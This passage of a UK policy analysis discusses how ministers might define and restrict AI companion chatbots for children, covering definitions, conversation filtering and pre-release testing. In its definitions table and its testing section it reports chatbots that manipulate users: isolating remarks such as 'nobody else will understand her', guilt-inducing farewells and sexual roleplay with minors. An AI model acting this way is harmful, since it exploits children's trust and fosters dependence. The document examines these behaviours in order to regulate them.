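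The survey clearly counted general assistants as companions, so the 79% is weak evidence about dedicated apps. But the low figure for romance suggests that the June plan targets a minority of use. That is no reason to drop it, since five per cent of teenage users is a lot of children, and sexual roleplay with a 13-year-old is worth stopping even if few want it. In the progress statement, a 13-year-old who had contacted Childline said that roleplaying sexual scenes felt more real than the explicit material she had seen online.

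In *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026), the law firm CMS reports criticism that a test based on a chatbot's primary purpose would miss general companion apps, which can foster dependency through characters that users create.

A broader definition has its own problems. McStay describes intimate functionality as "emulated empathy", meaning that a system appears to care about the user but feels nothing. This definition covers what makes a companion persuasive, but it also covers any assistant that says it is sorry to hear about a user's bad day. McStay says a broad definition would be extraordinarily hard to write into law, and easy for a well-funded company to argue its way out of. He suggests starting with the IEEE's 29 recommendations. They are more detailed than anything ministers have published, though he has an obvious interest in seeing them adopted.

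The table tests three possible definitions on exchanges with a 16-year-old. The results are inferences from the ordinary meaning of the words.

| Exchange | Sexually explicit interaction | Simulated romance | Emulated empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot helps write a love scene for a school play | Outside | Probably outside | Outside |
| It explains how to use a condom | Outside, if the rule excludes health information | Outside | Outside |
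| It says "I'm sorry, that sounds hard" | Outside | Outside | Covered |
| It plays a boyfriend who misses her, with nothing sexual | Outside | Covered | Covered |
| It tells her nobody else will understand her | Outside | Outside | Covered |
| It takes part in an explicit sexual roleplay | Covered | Covered | Probably covered |

None of the three definitions separates the replies most people would want to restrict from those they would want to keep. The definition based on empathy covers both the isolating remark and the kind one, while the definition based on sex covers neither of them, nor the boyfriend.

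Ministers could instead use two rules. A narrow rule on sexual interaction could borrow Part 5's sexual arousal test, which, applied to text, would not cover contraception advice or most school plays. The other could ban any chatbot from behaving in particular ways towards children, such as discouraging them from talking to other people or making them feel guilty for leaving.

The Department for Education already has similar product standards for AI tools in schools. CMS reports that under these standards developers should avoid phrases such as "No one else will understand" and should not design interactions that prolong use. A list of banned phrases would be too crude for fiction, since a knight in an adventure story can reasonably say "You can trust me". The rule would need to depend on whether the chatbot was talking about the child's real life. It is also unclear whether a way of talking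 counts as a "functionality" that ministers can restrict under section 214A.

Whatever definition ministers choose, some teenagers will turn to other services. CMS reports that when Character.AI barred minors in October 2025, small developers set up services to attract them and advertised on social media. These services were generally far less safe. That is a reason to restrict particular features rather than shut teenagers out of mainstream chatbots, and it makes enforcement against small apps more important.

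### Whether private conversations need monitoring

An illegal content duty on one-to-one chats sounds as if it would require providers to read them. Section 216A could also let Ofcom issue AI providers with notices about terrorism and child sexual abuse content, like those it can already issue to other services. The privacy concern is serious because people tell companions about their health, sex lives and families.

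But a chatbot's provider has to process each message in order to reply, whereas a company carrying encrypted messages between two people doesn't need to know what they say. The chatbot's provider can check each reply automatically before sending it, without storing the conversation or showing it to anyone. This wouldn't apply to a model that runs entirely on the user's own phone, but such a model probably wouldn't be an "internet service", so the duties wouldn't cover it.

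The greater risk to privacy comes after the filter flags a conversation. Suppose a service has a million conversations a day and 100 of them contain an illegal reply. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 90 illegal conversations and about 10,000 lawful ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

The regulations should treat blocking a reply and reporting a user as separate decisions, and require much stronger evidence for a report. A false alarm does little harm if it only makes the chatbot rewrite its reply, but if every flag sends the transcript to a member of staff or the police, thousands of people a day lose their privacy because of false alarms. Providers could reasonably reserve human review for cases where a more accurate check confirms the alarm or the user asks for help.

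Filtering can't deal with dependence, because no single reply shows it. A provider could detect it by measuring how long and how often a child talks to the chatbot, which is far less intrusive than analysing what the child says. But this would still create a record of the child's habits, so the rules on breaks should limit how long the provider can keep it and forbid using it for advertising.

### Whether to test chatbots before release

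Some MPs and peers want companies to test chatbots for safety before releasing them, much as makers of medical devices must. The progress statement records that some groups asked the government for safety by design and for risk-based duties on chatbots. Testing before release could stop an unsafe chatbot from reaching children, whereas a content duty may lead to action only after a child has read harmful content.

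The Act's approach overlaps with product testing. Its risk assessment duties already require a provider to assess a significant change before making it, and section 216A would let ministers extend those duties to standalone chatbots. A true product-testing regime would also ban a product's release until it met a standard that the company hadn't set itself.

Tests find common failures much more easily than rare ones. A tester could have found the manipulative farewells in the Harvard research in an afternoon. But to be about 95% confident that a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, a company needs around 3,000 test conversations with no failures. A chatbot that only just met that standard could still give a dangerous reply in up to 1,000 of a million daily conversations.

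Pre-release tests also can't show whether a child will become dependent after six months. They go out of date when the company changes the model, and they may miss harms that appear only in long conversations. Requiring a full review of every small update could also delay safety fixes.

Testing therefore makes most sense as an addition to continuing duties. Before launch, a company could have to pass standard tests on suicide, sexual roleplay with children and pressure on users to keep chatting. It could then have to monitor failures and repeat the tests after major changes. Outside testers should run at least some of the tests, because a company could choose easy questions for itself.

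Ministers could do part of this without another Act. Section 216A lets them impose duties on the design of AI services, but only in relation to illegal content. They could therefore require tests of whether a service encourages suicide or produces abuse images. Tests for manipulation or emotional dependence would probably need another Act, because section 214A lets ministers restrict what children can access but not set safety standards for it.
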